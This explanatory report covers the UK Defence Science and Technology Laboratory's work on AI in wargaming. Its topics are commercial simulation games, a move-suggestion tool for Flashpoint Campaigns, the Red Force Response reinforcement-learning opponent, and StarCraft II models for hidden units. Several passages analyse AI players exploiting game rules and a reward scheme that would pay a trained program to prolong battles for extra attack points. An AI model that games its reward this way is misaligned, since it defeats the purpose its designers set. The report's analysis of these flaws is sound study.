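# Dstl's work on artificial intelligence in wargaming and decision support

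## Wargaming at Dstl and the adoption of commercial games

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. It was formed in July 2001, when the government broke up the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. In 2023/24 Dstl had about 5,300 full-time-equivalent staff and an operating income of £1.1 billion, most of it from the ministry, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* (2024). Companies and universities delivered about half of that year's work under contract. Much of Dstl's work on AI in wargames is also contracted out, so contract documents are part of the public evidence about it.

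Dstl uses wargames for operational analysis, the use of models, data and games to inform decisions about forces, equipment and plans. Its Defence Wargaming Centre, at Portsdown West near Portsmouth, designs and runs the games and analyses the results. According to Dstl's *Defence Wargaming Centre*, the customers range from the front-line armed forces to the Cabinet Office. The games may be run by hand, on computers or using both. The centre is also the focus of research into new wargaming methods and tools.

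A second organisation, the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, works close by at Southwick Park. It belongs to the military command now called Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, which opened it on 21 March 2024 under its former name, Strategic Command. The Hub's staff consist of a uniformed team, an embedded Dstl team and a team from the defence company BAE Systems, according to its *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*.

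Official accounts differ on how the Hub and Dstl's centre divide the work. In Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *Wargaming wisdom* (2024), a Defence Academy course organiser whose post is linked to the Hub says the Hub does education and training, with some experimentation, while Dstl's centre does the analysis. But the Hub describes its own business as strategic wargaming for analysis, and aims to give a customer preliminary findings within 48 to 72 hours and a written report in two to four weeks. This overlap may explain why they signed a partnership charter in October 2024. Under the charter, they jointly take decisions that affect both centres and manage the demand for games, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Strengthening Defence Through Wargaming*.

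### What a wargame is

A wargame is a model of a conflict in which people's decisions shape events and events shape their decisions in turn. The Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses this definition instead of NATO's, which describes a war game as a simulation of a military operation, because NATO's leaves out the players. The ministry uses "simulation" to mean the running of models over time. A simulation can work out results inside a wargame, but it is not a wargame unless it has players.

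Suppose Blue, the friendly side, must get a battalion across a river by nightfall. It can take a short road through woods to a bridge in the north, or a longer road over open ground to a ford in the south. Each route gives Blue a possible plan, or course of action. Blue chooses the bridge and writes orders. Red, the adversary, sits in another room and has not seen the orders, but guesses that Blue will use the bridge and hides an anti-tank team in the woods.

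The next step is adjudication, which means deciding what happens. In this game, an umpire applies a written rule that an ambush of this kind stops the leading company on a roll of one to four on a six-sided die. The umpire rolls a three. Blue loses four vehicles and two hours, and has to choose again with less daylight and a new suspicion about the woods. Blue still does not know how many Red teams there are, and Red does not know whether the bridge attack was a feint. This uncertainty about the enemy's position and intentions is called the fog of war.

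A computer can run the ambush a thousand times with the same two sets of orders and no players. The ambush will stop Blue's leading company in about 667 of those runs. This is useful for seeing the spread of results, but whoever wrote the rule chose the two-thirds probability, and a thousand runs add no evidence for it. The runs also won't show what Blue would have done after the first ambush, or whether a different Red player would have watched the ford.

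Wargames are limited because each game gives only one result, and other players would have produced another. The ministry warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive, and that they can show an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Running several games with different players or starting conditions supports firmer conclusions but takes more of people's time.

Fog of war is also awkward to simulate by hand. Between 1942 and 1945, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit made players acting as convoy escort commanders view the game through a restrictive screen and hid the U-boats' tracks from them. The unit correctly concluded from its games that U-boats were slipping into convoys and attacking from inside. A computer can hide such information automatically, which is one attraction of digital games.

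### Two kinds of AI

The AI in Dstl's projects is mostly of two kinds, and they get their skill in different ways.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. In the river game, the program would receive the state of play (where the units are, how much daylight remains), choose an order, and get a reward of one if Blue crossed by nightfall and zero if it did not. At first it moves more or less at random. After each batch of games, the training procedure makes the choices that tended to precede a reward more likely. In self-play, the program or an earlier copy of it also plays Red. Once Blue favours the bridge, Red gains by hiding teams in the woods, which makes the ford worth trying, so the opposition gets harder as the program improves. Many such systems also train a value model, which estimates from the current state how likely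 each side is to win. The program can use this estimate to compare moves without playing every game to the end, and it can also help a tool suggest moves to a human player.

The best-known result of this kind that Dstl cites is AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. Dstl's *Learning from artificial intelligence with gaming* reports that it beat most professional players in 2019. Applying the method to military problems requires a simulation fast enough to run very many games and a reward that captures what a commander wants. The reward in the river example ignores casualties, so a program trained on it would sacrifice vehicles freely. It would also exploit any error in the ambush rule, because training inside the game would give it no way to tell that the rule was wrong.

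A language model is an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise and answer questions. In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and developers use a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct one more probable. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. They then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings and, in recent models, by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model writes one word or fragment at a time, basing each on all the text before it. A staff officer could describe the river in a paragraph and ask for three Red courses of action, and the model would supply them without ever having played the game. Its knowledge of ambushes comes from what people have written about them. Prediction alone does not ensure that a plan fits the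 distances and vehicle numbers in the scenario, and rewording the request may produce a different plan. Developers can connect the model to a simulation or rules program that checks the plan against those figures, though the check depends on the accuracy of that simulation or program.

### Command, Flashpoint Campaigns and Combat Mission

Both kinds of AI depend on a computer model of the battle. Dstl had its own analytical simulations, but they took considerable experience to operate. On 31 July 2019 it announced a contract with Slitherine, a computer games publisher in Epsom, to adapt games sold to the public. The contract was worth up to £1.5 million over two years. Dstl has since also dated the partnership to 2019, but it has not published the contract's exact start date.

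Dstl's *Commercial Gaming Industry Offers Creative Solutions to Defence Analysts* gives mostly practical reasons for using commercial games. The older tools prioritised algorithms over ease of use. Commercial games were easier to learn and had far more users, including some Dstl staff who played them at home and could quickly be trained to use them at work. Dstl would put in its own data and scenarios. A principal analyst named only as Nick called the games "just another tool for the job", saying that there were things they could not do and that Dstl's own simulations and manual games remained vital.

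Slitherine's marketing director told Rebekah Valentine that the company planned dedicated versions of two games, Command and Flashpoint Campaigns (*Slitherine enters contract with Dstl to develop games for UK military*). Dstl also adopted a third game, Combat Mission, from the developer Battlefront.com. The three games work at different scales.

Command covers the widest area. It models operations in the air, at sea, under water, on land, in space and in cyberspace, starting from the physics of the equipment, and uses an editable database of aircraft, ships and weapons from 1946 to the near future. Dstl said at a press event that it could use the game to help identify which systems in development to take forward (Army Technology, *Dstl partners with Slitherine*). The ministry later bought the professional edition in its own right, with the Hub as a main user. Strategic Command's *New wargaming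 and analysis software for Defence* (2024) announced the initial one-year contract that August.

Flashpoint Campaigns simulates ground combat at the level of a brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers. Iain McNeil, who heads Slitherine's professional business, Matrix Pro Sims, describes its model in a presentation as "top down" and based on effects, so it does not calculate every result from the physics of individual weapons. It also represents the cycle in which a headquarters observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Combat Mission simulates tactical fighting in three dimensions, with detailed physics and behaviour. Players can use it in real time or in turns. In the turn-based system that GameWatcher describes, both sides plan without seeing each other's orders and then act simultaneously, much as in the river example.

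Five years after the contract, McNeil said in an interview published by Matrix Pro Sims (2024) that more than 150 defence organisations in 23 countries were using Command. Only the development partners, Dstl and the US Marine Corps, had the professional version of Flashpoint Campaigns. The professional version of Combat Mission was still in progress, although Dstl had already used it for analysis. The additions for Dstl included data inputs and logs of what happened in each game.

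McNeil also argued for running a simulated plan hundreds or thousands of times to see which outcomes are most likely and which most dangerous. A manual game usually gives one result, with no sign of how typical it is. McNeil has a commercial interest in selling games, but his point about repetition is sound within limits. As with the thousand ambushes, if no person makes decisions during the runs, they are simulation by the ministry's own definition, and the opponent can do only what its script allows. A program that could play Red well would partly make up for this, which is much of the appeal of AI players for an organisation that already owns the games.

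### The claim of a 50% saving

Dstl wrote in its annual report of July 2024 that the work with Slitherine had led to "a 50% reduction in analysis time and costs". A case study, Dstl's *Gaming tech used to support Defence decision-making*, repeats the figure in the same words. Both documents list military contingency planning, wargaming the structure of the British Army, and analysing remote and autonomous systems as uses. McNeil also repeated the claim as evidence of what his company had made possible.

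Dstl gives no method for the figure in either document, and does not identify the studies it compared or the older tools and manual games that served as the baseline. It is unclear whether "analysis" means the whole of a study or only the part after play ends, and whether the costs include adapting the games. A large saving is believable, since software that is easy to learn and keeps its own records ought to save labour. But the figure is an unsupported official statement, and the vendor's repetition of it adds no independent evidence. The claim is also about commercial games, and Dstl does not attribute any of the saving to AI.

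### Games without a computer

Dstl also still makes tabletop games. On 8 September 2026 it launched *Defending Defender*, a boxed game about Russia's attempt to disrupt the passage of the destroyer HMS Defender through waters off Crimea in 2021, and the contest over public opinion that followed. Two to eight players play as the UK and Russia, each with its own challenges. They make decisions under time pressure and deal with unintended consequences. The game has three phases and takes about 45 minutes. Dstl designed it with the Joint Information Activities Group, a part of the Defence Academy that teaches strategic communications, which tested a prototype with about 1,500 users in its courses (Dstl, 2026). The boxed version needs no facilitator and is going out across the ministry, to 15 NATO nations and to institutions in Australia.

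The purpose here is to teach students by having them make the mistakes themselves, which a thousand automated runs would not do. The subject also suits a manual game. Even McNeil thinks manual games are better for ill-defined problems, where human factors are hard to model, and for provoking discussion. Dstl's wargamers also work outside the classroom. Dstl reported that over the previous 12 months they had delivered wargames and tabletop exercises on crises and operations, deterrence, defence against drones and the future structure of the forces, the last in support of the government's Defence Investment Plan. Dstl does not say which of these were manual games and which were computer games.

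## First studies of AI players and a tool that suggests moves, 2020 to 2023

While Slitherine was adapting its games, Dstl also wanted to know whether the kind of AI that had mastered Go and StarCraft II was ready for wargames, and it commissioned a review, *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), to find out. Dstl and its partners abroad hoped that AI would make wargames quicker, cheaper or better, and that it might discover new tactics for existing equipment or good uses for equipment still under consideration. The review is now dated. It deals almost entirely with reinforcement learning and with programs that search ahead through possible moves, and Dstl funded another review of AI in wargaming, by the Alan Turing Institute, in 2023.

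Goodman and colleagues sort wargames by their purpose. In planned force testing, tens to hundreds of people from several commands work through a whole operation, including its logistics, diplomacy and aftermath. Plan variation testing replays a single plan, often one produced by such an exercise, to study the points where a human decision could change its course. In concept and force development, players try out a proposed change, such as a new rifle or an autonomous land vehicle, and look for tactics that suit it. Procurement games compare a few products the ministry might buy, so analysts control the scenario tightly and repeat it many times.

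The review ruled out any significant role for AI in the largest exercises in the immediate future, because they depend on communication between many players, which AI research had hardly addressed. Concept development looked especially suitable for AI because its purpose is to find unexpected strategies, so the AI has less need to follow military doctrine.

### Why wargames are harder than Go

A Go player places one stone per turn on one of at most 361 points, while a wargame player gives orders to many units at once. If ten units have ten possible orders each, there are 10^10 (ten billion) joint orders for a single turn. A program that tried 1,000 of them at random would cover one in ten million.

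Ten orders per unit is also a low figure. In Flashpoint Campaigns, a move can pass through three waypoints, and each waypoint and the destination can be any hex on the map. On a map of 100 hexes, one unit therefore has 100^4, or 10^8, possible routes.

Players of Flashpoint Campaigns make few decisions. They enter orders at certain points and then watch 15 to 30 minutes of simulated time pass. Goodman and colleagues estimate one to ten decisions per game, compared with about 100,000 in Command. The Command figure looks too high, because they base it on one action per second over two to three hours, which comes to roughly 10,000.

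Hidden information adds a different difficulty, because under fog of war a program has to consider every arrangement of enemy units that fits what it has seen. Exact methods for doing this work only on toy problems, so practical programs sample possible arrangements and look for orders that do well on average. But if the program works out the best move separately for each sampled arrangement, it plans as though Red's position were known. In the river crossing, it always sends Blue by the other route, and scouting never appears worth the time. One crude remedy in the review is to give the program a bonus for scouting and for the amount of ground it can see.

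Go also starts from the same empty board every time, so a program loses nothing by specialising in it, whereas the maps and forces in wargames change from one scenario to the next. In 2020 there was little evidence that deep reinforcement learning, the form that uses large neural networks, could perform well in settings it had not been trained on. Goodman and colleagues expected any substantive change of scenario to require further training. Aims can also change during play, for example when a commander attacking a town is ordered to fall back and reinforce another front. A program trained only with rewards for taking towns is badly prepared for this. A program that plans by searching ahead copes better, because its user can change the aim and let it search again.

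Self-play is less convenient in wargames because the two sides usually have different forces and aims. Learning to get Blue across a river does not teach a program how Red should defend it.

In their review, Goodman and colleagues were still fairly optimistic overall. They judged many wargames "not fundamentally harder" than playing StarCraft to a high standard, and in one respect more forgiving than Go, because moving a unit by a few metres usually changes little unless it takes the unit out of a wood and into the enemy's sight. Cost was a harder problem. They cited rough estimates of more than $250,000 for one training run of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, and several million dollars for the StarCraft II work once staff are included, sums that Dstl could not spend on each wargame.

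### Opponents, doctrine and explanations

A program that trains against a single opponent may learn only how to beat that opponent. The review illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent favours rock, the program learns to play paper. An opponent that is also learning then switches to scissors, and the two can keep changing moves without either improving. The remedy is to train the program against varied opponents, including earlier versions of itself, so that it doesn't forget how to beat strategies it has already met. In rock-paper-scissors, this pushes the program towards choosing each option a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of rival programs for the same reason.

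An AI player that beats every opponent may still be unsuitable for a wargame, because some studies need Red to behave as a real Red commander would, within its orders and doctrine. Human players already tend to exploit the game's rules instead of addressing the military problem. They gamble everything on the last turn because the game ends before they face the consequences. AI players are particularly prone to this unless their developers specify the reward carefully. In a procurement study, a Red player that behaved this way could make one piece of equipment look better than another for reasons unrelated to war. In concept development, however, analysts may want unusual play.

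Developers can make a program play more like a human by training it to copy records of human games, but a program that only copies can fail badly in positions unlike those in the records. They can also reward the program for resembling human strategies, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. Or they can show people pairs of short clips, ask which behaviour they prefer, and train a model of those preferences to supply the reward.

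Goodman and colleagues called explainability "desirable rather than essential" and thought partial explanations were possible. An analyst who wants to know why the AI attacked a ship can remove a weapon from the ship and see whether the decision changes. The analyst can also inspect the other moves the AI considered, or watch the game again. This view is reasonable for a study that runs thousands of games, where analysts can look for patterns and rerun anything puzzling. It is harder to accept for a tool that advises one player about one move, because the player has to decide on the spot whether to trust it.

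### What the review recommended

The main recommendation was that Dstl build its future wargames to a common software framework. Existing wargames tended to run slowly and had no clean way for an AI program to read the state of play and enter orders. Developers also could not easily copy a game in progress. Programs that search ahead need to try an order on a copy, see what follows and then discard the copy.

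Goodman and colleagues advised starting small. They thought a submarine hunt by two or three destroyers was tractable, but an amphibious assault on a large archipelago with air and sea support was not. For a proof of concept, AI might handle the detailed movement of units while a human commander set their goals, or control a whole side in a small game with one fixed aim. It might also play one or both sides in concept development or procurement games, where analysts could use hundreds or thousands of runs.

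They also offered three technical designs. The first was a pair of neural networks in which a "manager" sets goals for the units. It would represent each unit by its abilities, so that Dstl could add a new type of vehicle without retraining everything. They speculated that about 100 ordinary processors and five graphics processors might train this system in around 12 hours, given a fast simulator and records of human games. The second used a network laid out like the chain of command to study how units share information. The third searched ahead using short scripts written by experts, such as "take cover" or "seek high ground", instead of individual movements.

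### A tool that suggests moves in Flashpoint Campaigns

In Dstl's next project with Flashpoint Campaigns, its industry partner Montvieux built a tool that assessed a human player's orders and suggested others, a more modest aim than building an AI player. The project had finished by about the end of 2021. The public account of it comes from a Dstl contract form, *Improvement of ML predictions from COTS game data* (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf). A separate project, Red Force Response, dealt with the enemy's plans.

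The tool uses two models that Montvieux trained on data it extracted from the game. A prediction model uses the current state of play to forecast the units' later positions and casualties. A value model estimates each side's chance of winning the scenario. If a Blue player is thinking of sending two companies to a bridge, the tool forecasts the resulting positions and losses and estimates Blue's chance of victory. The player can then change the orders and compare the results.

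To suggest moves, the tool runs the same process on possible moves it picks at random, rather than on the player's idea. It estimates the chance of success each would bring and shows the player those with the highest estimates. Dstl calls this a brute-force method.

Random selection can be useful if it finds a good joint order, even if it misses the best one. A thousand random tries will almost certainly include a good order if one in 100 is good, but the chance falls to about 0.1% if only one in a million is. Attacks that need several units to do the right thing at the same moment are probably rare among the possible joint orders.

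Ranking also magnifies errors in the value model. If 1,000 candidate orders all give Blue a 50% chance of winning, and the model's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the highest estimate will typically be about 82%. The tool will recommend that order even though it is no better than the others, and trying more candidates will inflate the top estimate further.

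Dstl acknowledged in the form that the predictions from Montvieux's models had "not yet proved sufficiently accurate" to give players good tactical insight or to produce reliably good suggestions. The form gives no error rates, so an outsider can't tell how inaccurate the predictions were.

### The March 2022 contract and better search

The form set out a contract, worth £60,079.80 before VAT, to improve the tool between 14 and 31 March 2022. Dstl addressed it to Newman & Spurr Consultancy, the lead contractor for simulation work under a framework agreement called Serapis. The form mentioned Montvieux only in connection with the earlier project.

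Less than three weeks left little time for the possible improvements. Dstl suggested giving the prediction model more information about each unit's surroundings, such as terrain and cover. It wanted the value model to look further ahead, perhaps through reinforcement learning on games already recorded. Slitherine would add each unit's standard operating procedure to the game's logs. Dstl also proposed replacing random selection with a more sophisticated method, such as Monte Carlo tree search.

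Monte Carlo tree search chooses which orders to try more selectively. It starts from the current position, tries an order, estimates how good the result is and records the estimate. It then returns more often to orders that have done well, while still trying some it has hardly tested. It gradually extends the promising lines further into the future, including the enemy's replies. A value model can supply the estimate at the end of each line. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with a value model in this way to choose its moves.

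The search also needs a way to work out the position that follows each order. If it cannot use a copy of the game, it could use Montvieux's prediction model, but errors would then carry over from each step to the next. Better search would therefore be of limited use without better predictions.

Ten units with ten possible orders each have ten billion possible combinations of orders, too many for tree search alone to handle. Some of the methods that Goodman and colleagues describe score orders for each unit separately and then combine the choices, which leaves the program 100 unit orders to score. It may miss plans that work only when units act together, so some versions also keep scores for whole combinations that have done well.

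Dstl expected most of the training data to come from Flashpoint Campaigns' built-in AI playing against itself, but wanted accurate predictions and useful suggestions in games between people. This resembles the single-opponent problem, because a value model trained on such games learns which positions win when both sides play like the built-in AI. A human player might do better or worse than the AI from the same position.

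Records of human play would help, and Dstl was collecting some human plans. McNeil says in his presentation that Dstl gathered them, partly to "seed" machine learning, from Fight Club, a grassroots group that encourages military professionals to play wargames throughout their careers. He does not connect those plans with the Montvieux tool.

### Classified scenarios and fog of war

Later in 2022 Dstl commissioned a further round of work, set out in a form titled *Improved Machine Learning for COTS*. The form gives a price of £94,885.11 before VAT and dates of 1 November 2022 to 31 March 2023. The official award notice (Dstl, 2022) names QinetiQ as the supplier and gives a start date of 10 November and a value of £94,855.11. The £30 difference looks like a typing error.

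Earlier work had mostly used a few simplified scenarios, which allowed quick training. Dstl now wanted to try the tool on classified scenarios from its own analytical wargames. The opponents would range from irregular forces to adversaries stronger than a peer, and the terrain from complex European ground to open, arid country. These scenarios would directly test the weakness that the 2020 review had stressed. Dstl wrote that the method might need only minimal changes, or might turn out to need larger ones.

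If the results showed that the models could cope with new situations, the contractor would move on to fog of war. Otherwise it would keep working on that problem. Until then the models had received full information about both sides, and the tool had displayed it to the user. In the river game, such a tool would send Blue to the ford because its data included the anti-tank team in the woods. Dstl recognised that even the best players could not realistically have chosen some of the suggested moves. The revised models would receive the exact positions of enemy units currently in view and the last known positions of units spotted earlier. They could also use the enemy's order of battle, the list of its forces, to estimate where the rest might be. Dstl wanted the suggestions to remain about as useful as before, which is a demanding target with so much less information.

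The contract was to end with a demonstration on a scenario that the contractor had not seen before. This test would be easier than it sounds, because Dstl would add the new scenario to the training data and see how well the model's design adapted. Success would show that the contractor could retrain the tool for a new battle, but not that an already trained model could give good advice in a battle that was not in its training data. The latter is closer to what a headquarters would need in a crisis, though retraining may be acceptable for an analyst who has weeks to prepare a wargame.

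Neither form includes a numerical standard. Dstl asks for "good" or "tactically useful" suggestions without saying who would judge them or what they would be compared with. A stronger test would compare players' results in the same scenarios with and without the tool.

Neither Dstl nor its contractors appear to have published results from either contract, so it is unknown whether the suggestions became reliable or whether the work ever dealt with fog of war. The later form still lists tuning the models and finding another way to choose moves among the improvements that might be necessary, which weakly suggests that the March contract had not settled them. The public record indicates that Montvieux built a working prototype and that Dstl thought it promising enough to pay for more work.

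### Games of hidden identity

In the same period Dstl paid for a study of a harder kind of hidden information, in which a player may not know who the enemy is. The study was part of the Machine Speed Strategic Analysis project. The study's contract form, Dstl's *AI Enhanced Wargaming*, gives dates of 1 February to 25 March 2022 and a price of £138,923.13 before VAT, more than the price of either contract to improve the Flashpoint tool. Newman & Spurr again led the work, with Cordillera Applications Group, Daden and BMT Global as subcontractors.

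The project concerned "sub-threshold" activity, which Dstl's later *Statement of Requirement* for the project (August 2022) defines as action intended to affect a competing power without giving it reasonable grounds to retaliate militarily. Often the target can see that something is happening and suspects who is behind it, or why, but cannot prove it. Dstl wanted software that could quickly go through large amounts of information, work out who was responsible for an action and what they intended, and propose responses.

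Werewolf has a similar structure on a small scale. A few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers, who try to identify the werewolves from what people say and how they vote. In a game with eight players, two of them werewolves, an outside observer should start by giving each player a 25% chance of being one. If a player then votes in a way that is twice as likely from a werewolf as from a villager, that player's chance rises to 40%. Later votes and statements raise or lower it. Saboteur, a card game in which some members of a tunnelling team secretly want the tunnel to fail, requires similar reasoning. Dstl also mentioned poker, where the players' identities are known but their cards and intentions are not.

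The analogy is limited because Werewolf players know from the rules that werewolves exist and what they want, and can learn over many games how they tend to behave. An analyst looking at a burst of hostile messages online may not know whether there is a coordinated adversary, and has far less basis for saying that an adversary is twice as likely as anyone else to act in a given way. Dstl seems to have recognised this, since it asked about games in which the AI player does not know whether an adversary is present.

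The study was to produce a literature review, including the limits of current AI, and recommendations for future work. The contract did not require the team to build or test a player. The August 2022 document does not report the study's conclusions, but it shows that Dstl next asked for a set of short fictional situations, or vignettes, on which it could later test its tools, with a core budget of about £50,000. Some vignettes would explore where the threshold lies and how the same act looks to different countries. Others would be tightly defined, with few variables, because Dstl judged that the AI of the time handled ambiguous problems poorly and would probably need such situations for its development. Ambiguity also made sub-threshold activity hard to analyse, so a tool that did well on the tightly defined vignettes might still fail on real events.

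## AI agents for enemy plans and staff planning, 2021 to 2024

While the Flashpoint tool gave one player one source of advice, Dstl's Intelligent Ship project in the same period tried out a warship's command team that took advice from several AI agents at once. An agent here is a program that handles one part of the work, such as navigation, and passes its output to people or other programs. *The UK's Intelligent Ship Project* (Cox, 2021), a conference presentation, described agents for power and propulsion, for damage control and for predicting enemy forces' next moves. Montvieux was building an agent that would turn written naval orders into a form the other agents could search, and turn their recommendations back into orders. The project looked ahead to 2040 and beyond.

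The main evaluation came later. Tate and Cooke reported in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* that Dstl's military advisors had operated the combined system in a naval scenario. The evaluation was qualitative and covered trust, usability and the operators' situational awareness. When an agent offered no course of action, operators did not know whether it had failed to find one or was still calculating, which affected both their trust and their awareness. None of the project's experiments used realistic data, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would cope with noisy sensors.

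Agents can also give conflicting advice. The navigation agent might recommend a course that avoids a collision while a weapon needs a different course to keep its target in view, and the ship may not have enough power for both. The company Decision Lab used reinforcement learning to build an agent that chose between such recommendations, a task Tate and Cooke call arbitration. In its last phase the project designed an air-defence team with several arbitrators, and considered simpler methods, such as written rules, for some of them.

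### Machine Speed Command and Control

Machine Speed Command and Control (MSC2), which ran from 2021 to 2024, applied the idea of mixed teams to headquarters. Dstl wanted to make planning and command faster and better, so that British forces could anticipate events and adapt sooner than their adversaries. The project centred on a "human agent collective", in which people and AI agents share the work of planning and use the same digital records of the situation and the plan. For example, an agent might add a possible enemy reaction to the shared record. If a planner rejected it, an agent working on a later part of the plan would have that decision in its data.

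The International C2 Institute's *MSC2* lists seven project papers from a September 2024 symposium in London. They include studies of StarCraft II and operational planning, both discussed below. The others cover the design of the collective, a planning process based on systems thinking, guidelines for one planning step, ways to model arguments, and evaluation methods. Red Force Response was also part of MSC2, but its paper appeared in the proceedings of a NATO meeting.

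### How Red Force Response works

Red Force Response looks for plans that an enemy could use against a given Blue plan. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes how their team at the consultancy Frazer-Nash trained programs to command Red in two simulators. One was the professional edition of Command, which can run without graphics to save time. The other was Frazer-Nash's own open-source Rapid Exploratory Modelling Toolset (RET), which is simpler and leaves out fuel, fatigue and morale. The team ran 128 copies of RET in parallel, compared with three of Command, and training in RET was almost nine times as fast.

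In the coastal scenario, played in Command, Blue sends two groups of tanks and a frigate to seize a small area of coast. If Red does nothing, Blue takes it within an hour. Red has the advantage in the air but can win only by concentrating its jets' guided weapons on the Blue land units. In the air scenario, played in RET, Blue armour advances on two bridges under the protection of surface-to-air missiles. Red has to stop the armour with a mixed force of aircraft before it captures the bridges. The battle lasts an hour, in ten-second steps.

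At each step, a Red unit can either move one two-kilometre cell north, south, east or west, or use its weapon. It receives numbers giving every other unit's distance, relative position, identity and side. In the air scenario it also receives each unit's type, ammunition and condition, but it gets this information only through its sensors and communications, which creates some fog of war. Chance and colleagues describe no such restriction in the coastal scenario.

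The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the result of each action with what the program had predicted. After each batch of play, it updates the probabilities of actions, but limits how far each can change. Suppose a jet attacks in a given position with a probability of 10%, and the attack goes well. With a typical limit of 20%, the algorithm gives no further credit for raising that probability above 12% in the same update. This makes it harder for one lucky batch to undo what the program has already learned.

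### Rewards for winning and for curiosity

In the coastal scenario, a unit earned 0.5 points for moving and 5 for attacking, and lost 10 for straying too far from the area. A win earned 100 points plus one for each step remaining from a maximum of 10,800, so a win after 3,000 steps was worth 7,900 points and a win after 6,000 was worth 4,900.

The bonus was meant to encourage quick wins, but the points for attacking can reward delay. A unit that delays victory by one step to attack again gives up one point and gains five. While its ammunition lasts, it could earn more by prolonging a battle that Red has nearly won. The 2020 review had warned about this kind of loosely specified reward.

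These rewards are extrinsic, because they depend on what happens in the battle. The team also tested an intrinsic reward for curiosity. A separate neural network predicts the next state of the game from the current state and the units' actions, and the program gets a larger reward the further the prediction is from what happens. If Red has never sent its jets around the south of the map, the predictions there will be poor and the reward for going there will be high. The network learns from each trip, so the reward shrinks as the trip is repeated. This encourages the program to keep exploring when it might otherwise settle on the first tolerable plan.

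A known weakness of curiosity rewards is that they can stay high when outcomes are random, because the program cannot learn to predict an event like a coin toss however often it sees one. Command decides its engagements partly at random, but in the coastal training the curiosity reward fell sharply after the early exploration, so random results do not seem to have kept it high.

For the air scenario, Chance and colleagues describe only extrinsic rewards. A unit earned one point for destroying a Blue unit, and every surviving Red unit earned another point if Red destroyed all the Blue armour. A small penalty for each step discouraged waiting.

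### What the results show

After training, Red won 91% of 200 evaluation games in the air scenario, compared with 27% for a plan written by a person. In the coastal scenario, the program trained on both extrinsic rewards and curiosity won 85% of 500 games, beating the one trained on extrinsic rewards alone by 18% and the one trained on curiosity alone by 14%. If those margins are percentage points, the other two won about 67% and 71%.

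The gap between 91% and 27% is far too large to come from luck in individual battles. With 200 games, the margins of error are about four and six percentage points. The quality of the human plan is less clear. Chance and colleagues compared the program with only one, and they do not say who wrote it or how long they had, whereas the program had played the battle 17,587 times. The comparison of rewards is weaker, because the team trained only one program with each. Reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results when repeated with the same settings, so luck in training may explain some of the 14% and 18%.

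Blue followed the same plan in every coastal game, so the program may have learned only how to beat that plan. The 2020 review described this danger of training against a single opponent. A planner would want to see Red's reply, change the Blue plan and see how Red replies to the change. The results don't show that the trained program could respond to a changed plan without more training. Chance and colleagues report no tests on new scenarios, and list training a Blue opponent and making the tool more general as future work. Both scenarios were abstract, and the weapons and sensors in RET were generic.

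To find out what the air program had learned, the team made heatmaps of where units spent their time and built a tool for playing back games. The heatmaps showed Red fighters gathering in the south-west, where they destroyed a Blue strike aircraft on its way to attack a satellite ground station. The team concluded that the program had learned to protect the station because the satellite gave Red regular views of the whole battlefield. In the playback, Red's aircraft waited at the edge of the Blue missiles' range until all those assigned to attack air defences could strike together. The strike aircraft then attacked the armour.

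These are understandable tactics, and a Blue commander could prepare for them. The explanation about the satellite is an inference from where the fighters went. The team could have tested it by switching off the satellite's reports and seeing whether the fighters still protected the station.

Chance and colleagues concede that a real Red commander might find the program's risks unacceptable. The reward makes this likely, because losing an aircraft deprives Red only of the points it might have earned later. A reckless plan that works can still show Blue the weaknesses in its own plan, so the tool could help find dangers even if it predicts poorly. *AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support tool* (2024), a guest article published by the technology trade association techUK, proposes that the tool label Red's plans as most damaging, most likely or highest risk. The experiments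 do not support a "most likely" label, because the program was trained to find winning plans, without evidence of how a real enemy tends to act.

Speed is also a problem. The article envisages a commander entering the current situation and the software training on it in the cloud. In the experiments, training and evaluation took about 16 hours for the air scenario and 35 for the coastal one on a single cloud machine. More machines would shorten this, although Chance and colleagues name licence fees as a key limitation of using Command. For an hour-long battle, the program would have to be trained beforehand and cope with any changes since then.

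### Hidden units and strategies in StarCraft II

A commander can enter only the known parts of the current situation. Another MSC2 team, at the firm Cambridge Consultants, worked on the parts hidden by fog of war. Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues, in *AI techniques in Gaming for C2*, describe two assistants for StarCraft II players. One estimates where the opponent's hidden units are, and the other identifies the opponent's strategy. Dstl chose the game because it has a programming interface and many recordings of human play.

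The team trained the hidden-unit model on recordings from a set of 79,806 games and tested it on games it had not seen. The model received a map of everything the player could see and estimated the rest. The team scored it by dividing the number of squares that the model marked and the enemy occupied by the number that were marked, occupied or both. If the model marks ten squares and the enemy occupies six of those and four others, the score is 6/14, or 43%.

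The model scored 42% for hidden units, compared with 26% for the best simple method, which assumed that the opponent's forces mirrored the player's own. For hidden mining sites, the scores were 72% and 19%. Much of the improvement came from things that do not move. The model was good at finding bases, mines and fixed defences, but had only a limited ability to find concentrations of mobile units, which are often the more urgent threat. The team also could not train it to use earlier moments in the game, and its input kept the last known positions of buildings only, so a scout's report from a minute earlier was little help unless it concerned a building.

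A second version also estimated its confidence, which tended to be lower where its errors were larger. But its scores fell to 31% for hidden units and 19% for mining sites, and on mining sites it did no better than the mirror method. A commander would want both accuracy and a reliable measure of confidence, but the team had to give up some accuracy to get that measure.

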